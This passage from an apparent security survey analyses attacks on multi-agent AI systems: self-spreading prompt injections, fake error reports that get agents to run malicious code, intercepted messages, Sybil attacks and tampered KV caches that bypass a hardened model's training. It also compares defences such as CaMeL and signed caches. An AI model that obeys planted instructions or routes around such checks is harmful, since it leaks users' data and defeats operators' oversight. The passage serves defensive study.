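| 2 | 3 | 20 of 56 | No | 37 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 | Yes | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 of 28 | No | 19 |

With 3 malicious messages and subsets of two, the 10 clean pairs fall short of the 19 votes required. The guarantee would hold only if at least 9 contaminated pairs happened to vote the same way as the clean ones.

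Larger subsets give the agent more information for each decision, but each subset is more likely to include a malicious message. They also take more computing. With 8 messages grouped into pairs, the agent has to run its network 28 times for every decision. It can use a random sample of the subsets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. If 2 of the 8 messages are malicious and the agent tries just one pair, the median's guarantee holds about 54% of the time.

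The proof also leaves room for unsafe actions. It guarantees only that some clean subset proposed the chosen action or, if the action is a quantity, that it falls within the range of the clean proposals. If some clean proposals would steer a van left around an obstacle and others right, the median might steer it straight into the obstacle.

Sun and colleagues tested the method in a food-collecting game with 9 agents and a stock-management task with 10, using subsets of two messages. With one or two malicious messages, agents earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer holds for the median, but the reward was still higher than without the defence. Under strong attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored messages.

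The messages in both tasks had a fixed format. The defence also worked in an extra test, the only one with learned messages, where agents moved around an image to recognise a handwritten digit.

Yu and colleagues found that the method did badly in their tasks even without an attack, because an agent that follows the consensus can't use information that only one sender has. Sun and colleagues assume that honest messages usually overlap. If one van sees the cyclist and seven honest vans don't, the majority may well propose driving on without violating the guarantee.

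Detecting and removing some of the malicious messages first would allow larger subsets. With 29 messages, 3 of them malicious, the median condition allows subsets of up to 5 messages. Removing one malicious message raises that limit to 8. To detect malicious messages, Sun and colleagues compared the action that each single message suggested with the median action. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the actions suggested by the hacked agents' messages differed more from the median. However, a message from the only agent that saw the cyclist would also differ from the median, so this check could remove the most useful message.

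### Collusion and fake identities

The certified method accounts for collusion, because its proof limits the number of malicious senders but lets them choose their messages together. Coordination can still decide a vote that doesn't meet the condition. For example, if five honest messages split two, two and one among three actions, three malicious senders can win by agreeing on a fourth action, but they might lose if each supported a different action.

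Other defences depend more heavily on attackers acting alone. Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't communicate, because doing so could expose them. Their filter handled two malicious agents in a team of four, but those agents didn't plan their messages together. Tu and colleagues found that attackers did more damage when they planned together. With two attackers among six vehicles, the score fell from 93 to 64 when each attacker worked alone and to 55 when they optimised their perturbations jointly. With three attackers, it fell to 52 when they worked alone and to 35 when they worked jointly.

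Sun and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker controls fewer than half of the messages, because hacking each channel takes resources. This argument fails if one attacker can easily pretend to be several senders (a Sybil attack), since the fake senders could then supply most of the messages.

Suppose a van receives 8 messages, one of them malicious. Without breaking into any other vehicle, the attacker can add two fake vans, which makes 3 of the 10 messages malicious. Only 21 of the 45 pairs of messages are then clean, fewer than half, so the median's guarantee fails for subsets of two. With six fake vans, 7 of the 14 messages are malicious, and the guarantee fails for subsets of one as well.

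A learned filter can't be relied on to detect fake vans, since their messages could look ordinary. The system could instead issue one cryptographic identity to each physical vehicle and ignore senders without one. That would keep fake vans from being counted, but the vans in a fleet often run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw that gives control of one van may be able to take over most of the others, along with their genuine identities.

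## Injected instructions in text between language-model agents

Language-model agents send one another requests as well as observations, so an agent often has to follow instructions in the messages it receives. An attacker who inserts an instruction into such a message may not need to know anything about the model's parameters.

### Why a model can't firmly separate data from instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a program looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the query and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because instructions and data reach it as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give some parts more authority, but the model may still follow an instruction that appears in the data.

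Injected instructions are harder to guard against in messages between agents. An agent that only summarises web pages could, in principle, ignore every instruction in them. A coordinator's message, however, normally contains a task the receiver has to carry out, and may also contain text the coordinator copied from a web page.

### From a web page to an agent that can act

Suppose a customer asks the repair service to email some advice about a noisy pump. An attacker has published a page about that pump that contains a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address.

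| Agent | Permission it uses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Fetching web pages | It includes the hidden instruction in its summary of the page |
| Coordinator | Giving tasks to other agents | It copies the summary into a request to the email agent |
| Email agent | Reading customer records and sending email | It takes the instruction as part of its task and sends the list |

The author of a web page has caused the company to send an email, even though the agent that read the page can't send email and the email agent never visits the web. Security engineers call the email agent a *confused deputy*, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

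*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an injected instruction passed from one agent to another. A user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contained an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else. The coordinator copied text from that site into its request to an agent that could use Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that agent added the malicious message to its plan.

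### An instruction that copies itself

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that a planted instruction can make each agent repeat it to the next. Their attack text also assigned different jobs to agents with different tools, and included a note where agents could add stolen data.

In one set of tests, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others then planned, summarised or edited the answer. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests of scams, malware links and manipulated content used 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. Each agent saw the full message history in one version and only part of it in the other.

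With the full history, the self-copying instruction succeeded 14% more often than a simpler one on GPT-4o, and 209% more often on GPT-3.5. For data theft with more than three agents, the simpler instruction did about 8% better, probably because copying gave each agent more to get wrong. With partial histories, the self-copying instruction succeeded about 20% less often, since it could be stopped by one agent failing to pass it on. But the simpler instruction rarely got past two agents under that condition.

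GPT-4o was more vulnerable overall than GPT-3.5. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored the injected instruction. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model followed the instruction incorrectly.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. If each agent meets one other per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so reaching every agent would take at least four turns in the smallest town and six in the largest.

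This spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The planted text included an instruction for that model to give it the highest score. Without this instruction, the infection died out after about three turns.

### Messages altered in transit

An attacker who can intercept messages between agents doesn't need the agents to copy injected instructions. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses a language model to read messages on their way to one victim agent, write instructions for that agent, and revise them as the conversation develops. The attacker knows the task, but not which models the agents use or how the agents are connected.

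The table gives success rates for agents that ran on GPT-4o in AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems. The chain and the fully connected group each had three agents.

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on biology answers | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Refusal to answer biology questions | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
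| A hidden file-scanning function in code | 97% | 91% | 92% | 77% |

The last agent in the chain receives messages only from the victim, so it can't compare the victim's answer with other agents' answers. In the fully connected group, honest agents can object to a wrong label, but they have less reason to object to an extra function if the program still works.

The victim's place in the speaking order mattered as much as the arrangement. In the fully connected group, the attack on biology answers succeeded 44% of the time when the victim spoke second and 95% when it spoke last. Wording also mattered, and the least persuasive version of the attack succeeded only 14% of the time against the second speaker.

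He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, whose agents form a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the two agents acting as chief executive and product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the agents that took part in coding. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, so the first two agents probably had no way to put code into the program.

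Signed messages would let agents reject this attacker's changes, but they would not have stopped the instruction about the customer list, because honest agents sent every message that carried it.

### False error reports

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied an attacker who controls only a web page or a file. The content imitates an error report and falsely claims that the system must run a file to read it. Coordinators rely on error reports to recover from real problems, so the coordinator may pass the file to an agent that can run code. Running the file gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

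The table shows how often a malicious web page led to this result across two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error, with ten trials of each combination.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, simpler coordinator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
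| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 58% to 64% for AutoGen, but the rows above have averages of 67% to 77%. Their averages for web pages and local files appear to be swapped.

Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials, and GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly. The attack by Triedman and colleagues, a false error message that contains a command, is still an instruction hidden in content, though they conclude that it is a new kind of attack. The comparison most clearly shows that a system can resist familiar wording and still fail against a more plausible message.

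One agent's refusal didn't always protect the system. In one trial, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a warning not to run it, and another agent ran it.

### Chains, stars and fully connected groups

Suppose each of five agents has a 90% chance of passing on a planted instruction. In a chain, the instruction takes four hops to get from the first agent to the last, so it arrives 66% of the time. In a star, where every message goes through a coordinator, it takes two hops to get from one outer agent to another and arrives 81% of the time. In a fully connected group, it takes one hop and arrives 90% of the time.

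More connections between agents help an injected instruction spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for unsupported claims. The claims' reproduction number, roughly the number of further agents that each affected agent affects, was 0.86 in a ring and 1.13 in a fully connected group. A claim tends to die out when this number is below 1.

However, this calculation ignores the honest messages that also arrive. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and found that other agents' decisions changed most in chains and cycles and less in fully connected groups. In a star, replacing the coordinator's answer had more effect than replacing an outer agent's. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a planted error reached final spread rates of 89% and 100% in two chains and 100% in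 each of two stars, so a coordinator doesn't necessarily stop errors.

These three papers studied claims, answers and errors, which may not spread the way instructions do. The harm also depends on what the system does. If it gives one joint answer, honest agents in a fully connected group may outvote the misled one. But if the attacker only needs one agent to send an email, the other agents' disagreement won't prevent it unless the system requires a majority to approve the email first.

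### Results on newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, to systems with several agents. Without added defences, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, so its low figure may partly reflect a tendency to refuse tasks in that test environment.

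Those attacks were fixed in advance, but in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one language model attacked another over several turns. It succeeded on average 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the rates varied widely between tasks. In a repeat test on protecting a secret, the attack succeeded in 30 of 60 trials against Opus but only 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4.

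Tests on single agents also give very different figures, and an operator can't infer much about a system's risk from any one of them. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but those roughly 60 successes achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports rates from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2 in one group of tasks.

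Self-copying instructions also work on some newer models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that were not directly connected but whose users shared files. The planted text instructed an assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send its future files through the attacker's service, which added a copy of the text to them.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, at least one assistant adopted the injected instruction in 80% of runs, and the instruction spread to another assistant in 57%. On average, 38% of assistants adopted the goal, compared with 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each additional hop with Luna had about a 71% chance of success, so the number of chains still spreading halves about every two hops. Finding an attack that worked on Luna took 4,002 test jobs, so better models may make these attacks harder to find but not impossible. Blocking uploads to unknown services would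 stop this version of the attack.

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack that spread up to five hops through a production-scale agent framework on isolated test networks. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has also seen self-copying injections emerge while training its models against attacks, but observed no effects outside simulated tools.

### Agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for sending tasks between agents. A message can follow either protocol exactly and still contain a planted instruction in its text. An attacker can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, which a model reads to decide which tool to use.

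In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) planted instructions in tool descriptions in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on the most vulnerable of three older models. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) used an example from Google's A2A samples to test injections with a small Llama 3 model. Both experiments used laboratory systems, so neither confirms a flaw in a deployed MCP or A2A service.

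Agents can also exchange a KV cache, which holds the keys and values a language model uses to attend to text it has already processed. The cache may carry an instruction that bypasses text filters.

### Labelling the source of text

The simplest defence is to label each piece of text with its source. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message, which lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Inserting a special symbol throughout untrusted text stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack.

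Using both methods together stopped all the attacks tested. But these attacks were handwritten, and an automated search might find one that works. The tests didn't measure whether the labels made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, a defence for single agents, uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program that fixes which actions the agent can take. The other model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. An instruction planted in that text might distort a summary, but it can't add an action to the program.

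Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outsider, then asked a coordinator agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. All three agents used CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the request as trusted user input and added the email to its plan. The malicious Slack message in the earlier test got through CaMeL in the same way.

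The proposed remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits each request into a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiver's planning model can't see. Software tracks where every value came from and rejects a request if its instruction contains anything from a tool. The coordinator can therefore ask the receiver to send "the provided content" to a colleague without showing that content to the receiver's planning model. Untrusted text can still make the message false, or determine which of several planned actions the agent takes.

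Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, however, CaMeL reduced the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, or about 14 of every 100 tasks in total.

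With GPT-5.5, no attack in the test succeeded even without a defence, so multi-CaMeL had no measured benefit, and it caused some tasks to fail. The best reason to use it anyway is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words an instruction. That may justify the failed tasks for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that only answers questions about opening hours.

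### Limiting permissions by origin

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions to allow. The basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a model's response the labels of everything the model has read. The repair service could let its email agent send a customer the web page summary they asked for, but not let the summary determine who else receives an email.

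These labels can block legitimate work. After the coordinator reads one web page, all its later messages, including a correct order for a new pump, carry the untrusted label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, *label explosion*, in which all data carry every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. A system can reduce the problem by working out which messages influenced a response, then generating it again from those messages alone.

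*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent use tools before it reads untrusted data and restricts their use afterwards. All the models tested resisted all 105 attacks from the Slack part of AgentDojo with both this method and CaMeL, so the test doesn't show which is more secure.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that these restrictions reduced usefulness less in systems with more densely connected agents. The connections that give an attack more routes may therefore also reduce the usefulness lost when labels are enforced. The analysis didn't run any language models, so it doesn't measure how many tasks real agents would complete.

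Under a simpler rule, each agent gets only the tools its role requires, regardless of where a request came from. In Paul and Nandy's tests, this stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. But injected instructions in tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. They didn't report how the rule affected the number of tasks completed.

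The email agent needs permission to send email, so limiting its tools by role wouldn't protect the customer list. The repair service could instead have ordinary software take the recipient's address from the requesting customer's account. Text on a web page then couldn't change the address, but a customer who wanted the advice sent to someone else would have to forward it.

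## Tampering with internal states passed between language models

When the reading agent sends the coordinator a text summary, a person or a filter can inspect it on the way. Some newer designs replace the summary with the reading agent's KV cache, the stored numbers it would have used to write the summary. This saves computing time, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

### What a KV cache contains

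A language model processes text in layers. In every layer, several attention heads each compute two vectors for every token, a key **k** and a value **v**. To produce the next token, a head computes a query **q** and combines the values of the earlier tokens:

output = Σ a**v**, where each weight a is proportional to exp(**q** · **k**/√d)

and d is the number of entries in a key. The key affects how much weight an earlier token gets, and the value determines what that token contributes.

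Suppose two earlier tokens have exponents of 2 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 1 and −1. The weights are about 88% and 12%, so the output is 0.76. An attacker can change this output without changing the text. Changing the first key so that its exponent drops to 0 makes the weights equal and the output 0. Changing the first value to −1 instead makes the output −1.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them. Filling this cache for the first time is called *prefill*, and it takes longer for longer texts and larger models. An agent that receives a text message has to run prefill on it, even if the sender has already processed the same material. If both agents run the same model, the receiver can skip this work by reusing the sender's cache.

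The cache is much larger than the text. Qwen3-4B, a small model used in several of the experiments below, has 36 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, a single token takes 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 147,456 bytes in the cache, compared with about four bytes as text.

### Translating a cache for another model

One model can't directly use another's cache, because each model has its own internal representation. A *mapper* is a learned component that converts the cache of one model (the source) into a form another (the target) can use. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple mapper for models of different sizes from the same family.

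For each layer of the target, their mapper uses the source layers that best predict it, eight of them for one pair of models. Keys also encode each token's position through a rotation, so the mapper undoes the source's rotation and later applies the target's. In between, it multiplies the source's numbers by a matrix **W** and adds a constant. To find **W**, the designers run both models on the same texts and calculate

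**W** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**Y**,

where each row of **X** holds the source's numbers for one token and the same row of **Y** holds the target's. This is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a small penalty, set by λ, on large entries in **W**. Heo and colleagues fitted the mapper on 500 extracts of educational web text, which took between 47 and 87 minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors.

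Converting another model's cache instead of prefilling the text can save a lot of time on long prompts, but it saves little on short ones. For a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 7.0 seconds to prefill the text, while converting the 14-billion-parameter model's cache took 0.28 seconds. For 64 tokens, the times were 62 and 14 milliseconds.

The answers get worse, but how much worse varies widely between pairs of models. In four of the six pairs, the target kept between 73% and 98% of its usual accuracy, averaged over five tests. In the other two, it kept only 42% and 44%. The averages also obscure large differences between tests. One large Llama model kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage but only 18% on school maths problems.

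A good fit to the calibration texts didn't reliably predict good answers, so an operator can't tell from the fit alone whether the target model will behave normally. The fitting procedure also doesn't reward preserving what the target model learned about security.

### A hardened model that never reads the page

In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's security training in such a transfer. They used three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3) and four types of mapper: Heo and colleagues' ridge mapper; a version with small neural networks; CacheBridge, which fits a separate linear map for each head; and SwaT, which also works between models that split text into tokens differently. They fitted each type once on educational web text, the published default, and once on chat conversations, for 24 settings in total. In many of these,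 the transfer also weakened the target's refusal of harmful requests.

The prompt injection test used the eight Llama mappers. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted data. The source was a smaller Llama model without this training. As in the repair service, the source read the outside content for the target, but returned its cache instead of a summary. The target then processed only the last token of the prompt before answering.

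The main test used 208 requests, each with a planted instruction to print a certain word, and covered eight variants of the attack. A second test used 3,000 questions about paragraphs that contained an unrelated task.

| How the answering model got the text | Followed the instruction, main test | Carried out the task, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened model processed it itself | 0.4% | 2.1% |
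| Ridge mapper, default | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| CacheBridge, default | 26.2% | 6.8% |
| Neural-network mapper, default | 27.3% | 8.7% |
| SwaT, default | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| SwaT, fitted on chat | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| Cache from unhardened 8B model, no mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Unhardened 8B model processed it itself | 34.7% | 24.8% |

In the control without a mapper, Meta-SecAlign-8B could use the unhardened 8B model's cache without conversion because the two models have the same design. It kept its normal accuracy but still followed 31.9% of the injected instructions, so conversion errors can't be the main cause. The security training doesn't carry over because it changed the parameters that Meta-SecAlign-8B uses to encode untrusted text, and those parameters aren't used when another model encodes the text.

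Some protection survived in the parameters that produce the answer. With the default ridge mapper, the hardened model followed 29.7% of the instructions, compared with 41.6% for the unhardened model. One mapper in the chat group seemed to preserve the defence in the main test, where the hardened model followed only 1.9% of the instructions, but the model often refused the whole request, and it carried out 20.1% of the planted tasks in the second test.

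The attacker in these tests only wrote the outside content and knew nothing about the models or the mapper. An attacker who searched for better wording might have succeeded more often. But the main test measured whether a model printed a word, which is easier than getting an agent to misuse a tool. Baser and colleagues tested only one hardened model, and its mappers had been fitted for the unhardened version. Refitting them might help a little, but the control without a mapper suggests it wouldn't restore the defence.

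If the repair service's reading agent sent the pump page as text, the hardened coordinator would encode the page itself and would probably ignore the hidden instruction, much as it did natively. If the reading agent sent a cache instead, the company would have to harden that agent too. Baser and colleagues didn't test whether a hardened source's protection would survive the mapper.

Errors also accumulate over repeated transfers, because each mapper introduces some and the next one converts them along with the rest of the cache. When Baser and colleagues passed caches back and forth between two models, accuracy on maths problems fell significantly in all 24 settings from the third transfer on. With CacheBridge and the Qwen models, it fell from about 91% to 8%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at 71%. Someone who controls how agents hand work to one another could therefore make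 a system nearly useless at some tasks while it still passes a simple check.

### False caches between copies of one model

An attacker who can write to the cache can manipulate a model without a mapper or a hidden instruction. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) replaced part of a model's cache with part of a cache from a different topic, which steered the model's text without changing the visible prompt. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) describes attacks on caches that agents pass to one another, and reports that changes at these handoffs did more damage than changes elsewhere. The attacks in both papers need privileged access to the system. *HijackKV* (2026) instead studies how an attacker might hijack a model's output by exploiting a server's rules for matching and reusing caches.

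*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested false caches in a team whose members all ran Qwen3-4B. Each of several specialists received part of the evidence for a question and sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. The coordinator combined what the specialists sent into an answer. A separate verifier could check the written statements but didn't see the caches.

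Sending caches seemed to improve accuracy when there was no attack. The team answered 33.8% of 65 questions correctly when the specialists sent caches and 23.1% when they sent only text. That difference could be due to chance, but on a separate set of 7,405 questions the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches for the 65 questions averaged about 279 megabytes per question.

In the attacks, one specialist was malicious. Most attacks changed only the part of its cache that held a few internal reasoning steps, which the specialist had added after processing its evidence. The table also shows how often a simple filter rejected the malicious specialist. The filter looked for keys more than 1.25 times the typical size of the other specialists' keys.

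| What the malicious specialist did | Correct answers out of 65 | Rejected by the size filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 21 | 0 |
| Argued for a chosen wrong answer | 15 | Not tested |
| Replaced the reasoning steps with random numbers | 0 | 65 |
| Multiplied the reasoning steps by 8 | 0 | 65 |
| Reversed their sign | 23 | Not reported |
| Made a random change but kept the normal size | 23 | 0 |
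| Substituted steps from another question at normal size | 22 | 0 |
| Optimised a change of normal size against the coordinator | 5 | 0 |

The random changes serve as controls. Random numbers ruined the answers when they were unusually large but had no clear effect at normal size. The optimised attack was also of normal size, so its damage must come from the direction of the change, as in the attack on the vehicles' feature maps.

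This optimised attack requires an attacker who can calculate gradients through the coordinator and knows the correct answer to each question. When Brito and Baquero reused a change optimised for a neighbouring question, the team still got 16 answers right, which isn't clearly different from 21. Using a single change for all questions did no harm.

A malicious specialist that simply argued for a wrong answer got the coordinator to choose it on 27 of the 65 questions, but the overall loss of accuracy could have been due to chance. Under comparable attacks, the text-only team answered 28% to 32% of the questions correctly, more than the 23% it scored without an attack. This increase shows that small differences on 65 questions are weak evidence, though a fall from 21 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance.

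Checking the written statements didn't solve the problem. When the specialist argued for a wrong answer, the verifier missed 32 of the 65 false statements and rejected 89 of the 188 honest ones. An attack that changed the cache could leave the malicious specialist's statement looking normal.

Brito and Baquero also trained a detector to recognise malicious caches. After they optimised the attack to evade the detector as well, it rejected none of the 65 malicious specialists. The team of models did slightly worse with this detector than when it dropped specialists at random.

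### What each defence checks

Brito and Baquero propose a *keyed manifest*, a signed description of each cache. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a watermark in the cache's numbers. HandoffGuard, by Baser and colleagues, changes the cache without verifying it, so that the target behaves more as it would if it had processed the text itself.

| Defence | What it establishes | What can get past it |
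|---|---|---|
| Keyed manifest | The cache is exactly the one that the key holder signed | A key holder that signs a malicious cache |
| KVMARK | The cache still contains a pattern made with the sender's key | Harmful changes that leave enough of the pattern |
| HandoffGuard | Nothing about the origin; it corrects the cache before use | A source that someone has trained against the guard |

A keyed manifest lists the sender, the session, the model, the shape of the cache, and short digests of the written statement and the cache's contents. The sender uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for this list. Changing even one number in the cache changes its digest, so the receiver can detect the tampering.

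In Brito and Baquero's tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These tests replayed records from earlier experiments, and the records didn't include the caches' full contents. In separate tests on actual cache data, the check rejected a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key. Standard cryptography should produce this perfect score, and an attacker without the key can't improve their chances by optimising the change.

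The system also needs a rule for what to do after a failed check. When the coordinator ignored the specialist whose check had failed, the team got 22 of the 65 questions right, about as many as without an attack. When it kept that specialist's written statement, the team got only 12 right. But on 100 questions from the larger set, keeping the statement worked just as well as ignoring the specialist. Brito and Baquero didn't measure the overhead in a production system, but a modern server would probably take less than a second to compute a digest of 279 megabytes.

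Like a signed text message, a manifest protects against changes in transit, but not against a malicious specialist with a valid key or a hidden instruction that honest agents pass on. A mapper that converts the cache would have to verify the source's code first and then sign its own output.

**Watermarking.** KVMARK selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value, and adds a small amount to some of them while subtracting it from others:

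Ṽ = V + ασ,

where V is the original number, α is the strength of the mark, and σ is either 1 or −1. A secret key determines which numbers to change and the sign for each layer, head and token. To look for the mark, the receiver multiplies each number by its secret sign and averages the results. The mark then always contributes +α, while the original numbers mostly cancel out.

For example, suppose the original numbers in a layer typically vary by 0.5 and α is 0.03. A 14-token text gives 14 × 8 × 16 = 1,792 marked values. Random variation in their average would be about 0.5/√1,792 = 0.012, so a mark of 0.03 is detectable in the average but not in any single number. KVMARK varies the mark's strength across layers and combines the results into one score.

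Beheshti and Xu tested the mark on four agents that ran Qwen3-4B. All 1,500 caches scored at least 0.291 with the correct key and no more than 0.007 with a wrong one, so a threshold of 0.01 separated the two cases perfectly. The mark had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy.

Beheshti and Xu also report 100% detection under attack, where "detection" means finding the watermark rather than the tampering. KVMARK treats a cache as verified if its score is above 0.01, and every altered cache in these tests scored higher than that, so the receiver would have accepted them all.

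One attack in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* takes the average difference between normal caches and caches from attacked runs and adds it to a new cache. At one strength, this cut the agents' accuracy on maths problems from 92.4% to 1.4%, but lowered the watermark score only from 0.307 to 0.302. The scores of unaltered caches vary by more than that, so even a stricter threshold wouldn't reliably catch the attack. A stricter threshold could catch some cruder attacks, which lowered the score to between 0.036 and 0.28.

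KVMARK can also compare scores layer by layer, and in one experiment this identified all 17 attacked layers without a false alarm. But Beheshti and Xu compared altered and unaltered versions of the same caches, averaged over 500 examples. A receiver normally has only one version of one cache, so its task would be much harder.

The watermark is more useful for detecting a cache that someone has replaced completely. In a separate test with 500 wrong keys, 0.4% passed. All 500 caches copied from an earlier question passed when the key didn't depend on the user's question, but only one passed when it did. The watermark can also reveal an agent that discards what it received and makes up its own content. Later agents add to the cache without changing the earlier part, so the first agent's watermark should remain at the end. It did in all 500 normal runs, but in at most 5 of 500 when an agent in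 between ignored its input.

Beheshti and Xu also tested four attacks meant to remove or overwrite the mark, in which the attacker knows the scheme but not the key. All four failed. This result has limited importance, because an attacker who wants to change the answer can leave the mark in place.

For a text of 14 tokens, KVMARK took about 224 milliseconds to add its mark and another 154 to check it. Both times grow in proportion to the length, so a text of 1,400 tokens would take about 38 seconds in total, far longer than prefill. Beheshti and Xu attribute most of the delay to unoptimised code. KVMARK also requires all agents to have the same architecture, and nobody has shown that its marks can survive being passed through a mapper.

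HandoffGuard is a small neural network between the mapper and the target that corrects the cache the target receives. It adds a correction to the converted keys and values for each token and layer. During training, the target answers each prompt twice, once after processing the text and once from the corrected cache. Training makes the second answer more like the first, including when the source model has lost its safety training.

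Baser and colleagues trained a milder and a stronger version of the guard. Without a guard, an untrusted source of this kind led the targets to comply with 52% to 60% of harmful test requests. The milder guard reduced this to between 23% and 27%, at most 4.5 percentage points above the targets' normal rates. It had little effect on ordinary accuracy and sometimes improved it. The stronger guard reduced compliance to between 9% and 16%, but on Llama it also made the target refuse 14% of safe requests in a standard test, up from 7%.

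The guards reduced prompt injection mainly by making the target refuse requests. With the ridge mapper, the hardened model followed 29.6% of injected instructions without a guard, 10% with the milder guard and none with the stronger one. With the stronger guard, the model refused 94% of requests that contained an injected instruction, but also 18% of those that didn't. In the repair service, the hidden instruction would no longer control the answer, but the customer would probably get no advice about the pump.

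HandoffGuard adds a delay of between 3.6% and 8.2% of the time the target would need to prefill a long text. If the same range applied to Heo and colleagues' 32,000-token prompt, the transfer would still be about 8 to 13 times faster than prefill, instead of 25 times.

The guard's security depends on keeping its parameters secret. Baser and colleagues used the stronger guard's parameters to fine-tune an untrusted source to get past it, and the targets then complied with 73% to 88% of harmful requests. The same fine-tuning without access to the guard left the rate at 12% or less in the two model families where they tried it. A leaked guard would have to be retrained, which takes longer than replacing a leaked cryptographic key, and the old attack might still work on the new guard.

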